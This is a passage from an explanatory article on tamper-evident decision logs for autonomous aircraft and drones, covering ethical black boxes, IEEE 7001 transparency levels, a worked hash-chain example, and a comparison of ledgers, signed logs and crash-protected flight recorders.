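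| What the pilot's screen showed, and what the pilot did | Whether the pilot had a real chance to step in |
| Commands sent, and how the aircraft moved | Whether the aircraft carried out the choice |
| Who approved the limits, and when | Who is answerable for them |

The readings must be the ones the software used at the time. If engineers later correct a sensor's calibration and store only the corrected values, the replay may make it look as if the software ignored a danger it couldn't have detected.

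Most of a decision record takes little space. Two hundred readings of 4 bytes each, stored ten times a second, come to 28.8 megabytes an hour. But video from one camera at 5 megabits a second comes to 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so designers may keep only the minutes around a landing decision. An investigator can then check the video of the chosen field but may have none of the fields the aircraft passed earlier.

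Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder of this kind in 2017, which they called an "ethical black box". They argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously log sensor data and the system's internal state. A conventional flight recorder can show that an aircraft turned left, but the reason may exist only in the planner's internal state. The box stores facts that people can use to judge whether an action was ethical, but it doesn't make that judgment itself, as its name may suggest.

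IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for autonomous systems, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. A drone might therefore score well for investigators and badly for pilots. For users, a level 3 system can answer "why did you just do that?", and a level 4 system can also answer "what would you do if...?" Designers can use the levels to state how much explanation they provide, and buyers or regulators can specify a level, but the standard doesn't determine which level a cargo aircraft ought to reach.

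Standards for the AI Act's record-keeping requirement are still in draft. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a European draft that distinguishes changes inside a system, such as new sensor values, from changes outside it, such as a different user. A companion draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, defines a common way to organise AI logs, and iTeh Standards lists its expected publication date as June 2027. A developer who logged only changes might leave out the routes the planner considered and rejected, which an investigator would want most.

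### A hash chain with three entries

A complete record is useful only if nobody has altered it. Khan and Yairi's architecture stores its records in a blockchain for this reason, and a blockchain relies on hash chaining. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. In a chain, each digest depends on the new entry and on the digest before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

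Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_i$ is its digest and $H$ is the hash function. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, let $H$ multiply the previous digest by 7, add 13 times the figure in the new entry and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from a digest of 100.

| Entry | Figure | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump has a 5% chance of failing within 40 minutes | 40 | 700 + 520 = 1,220 | 220 |
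| The aircraft diverts to an airfield 25 minutes away | 25 | 1,540 + 325 = 1,865 | 865 |
| The pilot gets 10 seconds' warning | 10 | 6,055 + 130 = 6,185 | 185 |

After a crash, someone changes the 40 minutes to 90 to make the pump look healthier. The first digest should now be 870, but the log still contains 220, so an auditor who repeats the calculation finds the change. If the forger replaces 220 with 870, the second digest is wrong, because it should now be 415 instead of 865, and correcting the second makes the third wrong.

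With a three-digit digest, a forger could find a different entry with the same digest in at most a thousand tries. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible digests, a number with 78 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest.

### Why someone outside has to hold a digest

The forger can still succeed by recomputing every affected digest. If the chain reads 870, 415 and 035, every calculation works, and no one can tell from the log that it ever contained other numbers. Even with SHA-256, computing new digests takes only a moment, so anyone who controls every copy of the log can do this. Extra copies don't help if they are all on the operator's own servers.

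The remedy is to give the latest digest to someone the operator doesn't control. If a regulator received the digest 185 before the crash, a chain that ends in 035 can't be the original. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly digest of its customers' records in the *New York Times*. A forger who wanted to rewrite those records unnoticed would have had to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it.

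The outside digest also shows when entries are missing from the end. If the operator deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain ending in 865, and only the regulator's copy of 185 shows that something followed.

A digest protects only the entries made before it. If an aircraft sends one every ten minutes, most recently at 14:00, and crashes at 14:07, the operator could rewrite the last seven minutes of the record, which matter most to the investigator. Sending a 32-byte digest after every two-second planning cycle would reduce the gap to about two seconds and would need only 128 bits a second, which even a slow satellite link can carry.

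Entries can be false even if their digest has been lodged. If a drone with a drifting navigation signal, like drone 6 in Khan and Yairi's simulation, recorded the wrong position, the chain would preserve the error.

The entries may also be incomplete. A drone with the logging fault in Khan and Yairi's pseudocode would produce an unbroken chain with no decisions in it. If the planning cycles were numbered and each required an entry, an auditor could detect this error by comparing the number of entries with the length of the flight.

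People may also misread unaltered entries, such as an attribution score stored without the name of the output it explains, and a chain can't supply that missing name.

### Ledgers, signed logs and flight recorders

A blockchain is one of several places to keep the record. In a permissioned ledger, known organisations such as an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator hold copies and agree on each addition. They could rewrite the record only if enough of them colluded. Anyone can join a public ledger such as Bitcoin, which makes records very expensive to rewrite but slow to confirm.

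A signed log is simpler. The aircraft digitally signs each entry with its secret key, and a reader can check the signature. But whoever holds the key can sign false entries, so a signed log also needs outside digests.

| Method | Delay | Privacy | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissioned ledger | Under a second in its developers' 2018 tests of Hyperledger Fabric | Members can read what they share | Entries wait on board, unconfirmed |
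| Public ledger | About 10 minutes for one Bitcoin block, and an hour for the customary six | Anyone can read the entries, and nobody can erase them | Entries wait on board, unconfirmed |
| Signed log with outside digests | Under 40 microseconds to sign an entry with the Ed25519 method on a 2.4 GHz processor, plus the time to send a digest | The contents stay with the operator | Recording continues, but the key holder could rewrite new entries |
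| Crash-protected recorder | No network delay | The law can restrict access to investigators | Recording continues |

The Fabric tests ran on computers in data centres, where Fabric handled more than 3,500 transactions a second, so they don't show how it would perform over an aircraft's radio. None of these delays has to hold up the aircraft, because its software can act first and get its entry confirmed later, although the entry has less protection until then.

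Privacy is a good reason to keep the record itself off any shared ledger. The record may contain a pilot's voice or pictures of people in their gardens, and European law sometimes gives people the right to have such data erased. Publishing only the digest avoids most of this problem. If an entry has few possible values, such as "override" or "no override", an outsider could hash each one to find the match, so the software should add a random number to every entry before hashing it.

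None of the first three methods protects data that is still on board when the aircraft hits the ground. Airliner recorders have to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. A flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data. But investigators may have to wait for the data. They recovered the recorders of Air France Flight 447 from the Atlantic in 2011, almost two years after the crash. Many small drones carry no crash-protected recorder.

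The cargo aircraft could combine these methods by writing a signed, chained log to a crash-protected recorder and sending each new digest to the regulator. The regulator would learn nothing about the flight from the digests, but could later use them to check whether the recovered log was the original. A shared ledger is worth its extra complexity when several organisations contribute entries and don't trust any one of them, or the regulator, to keep the order of events.

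A spacecraft can't wait for a ledger on Earth to confirm an entry, because a round-trip signal from Mars can take up to 44 minutes. It has to record a fault, such as a sticking valve, and its own response locally, then send digests of those records when it next makes contact. If it never makes contact again, controllers will have only what it had already sent.
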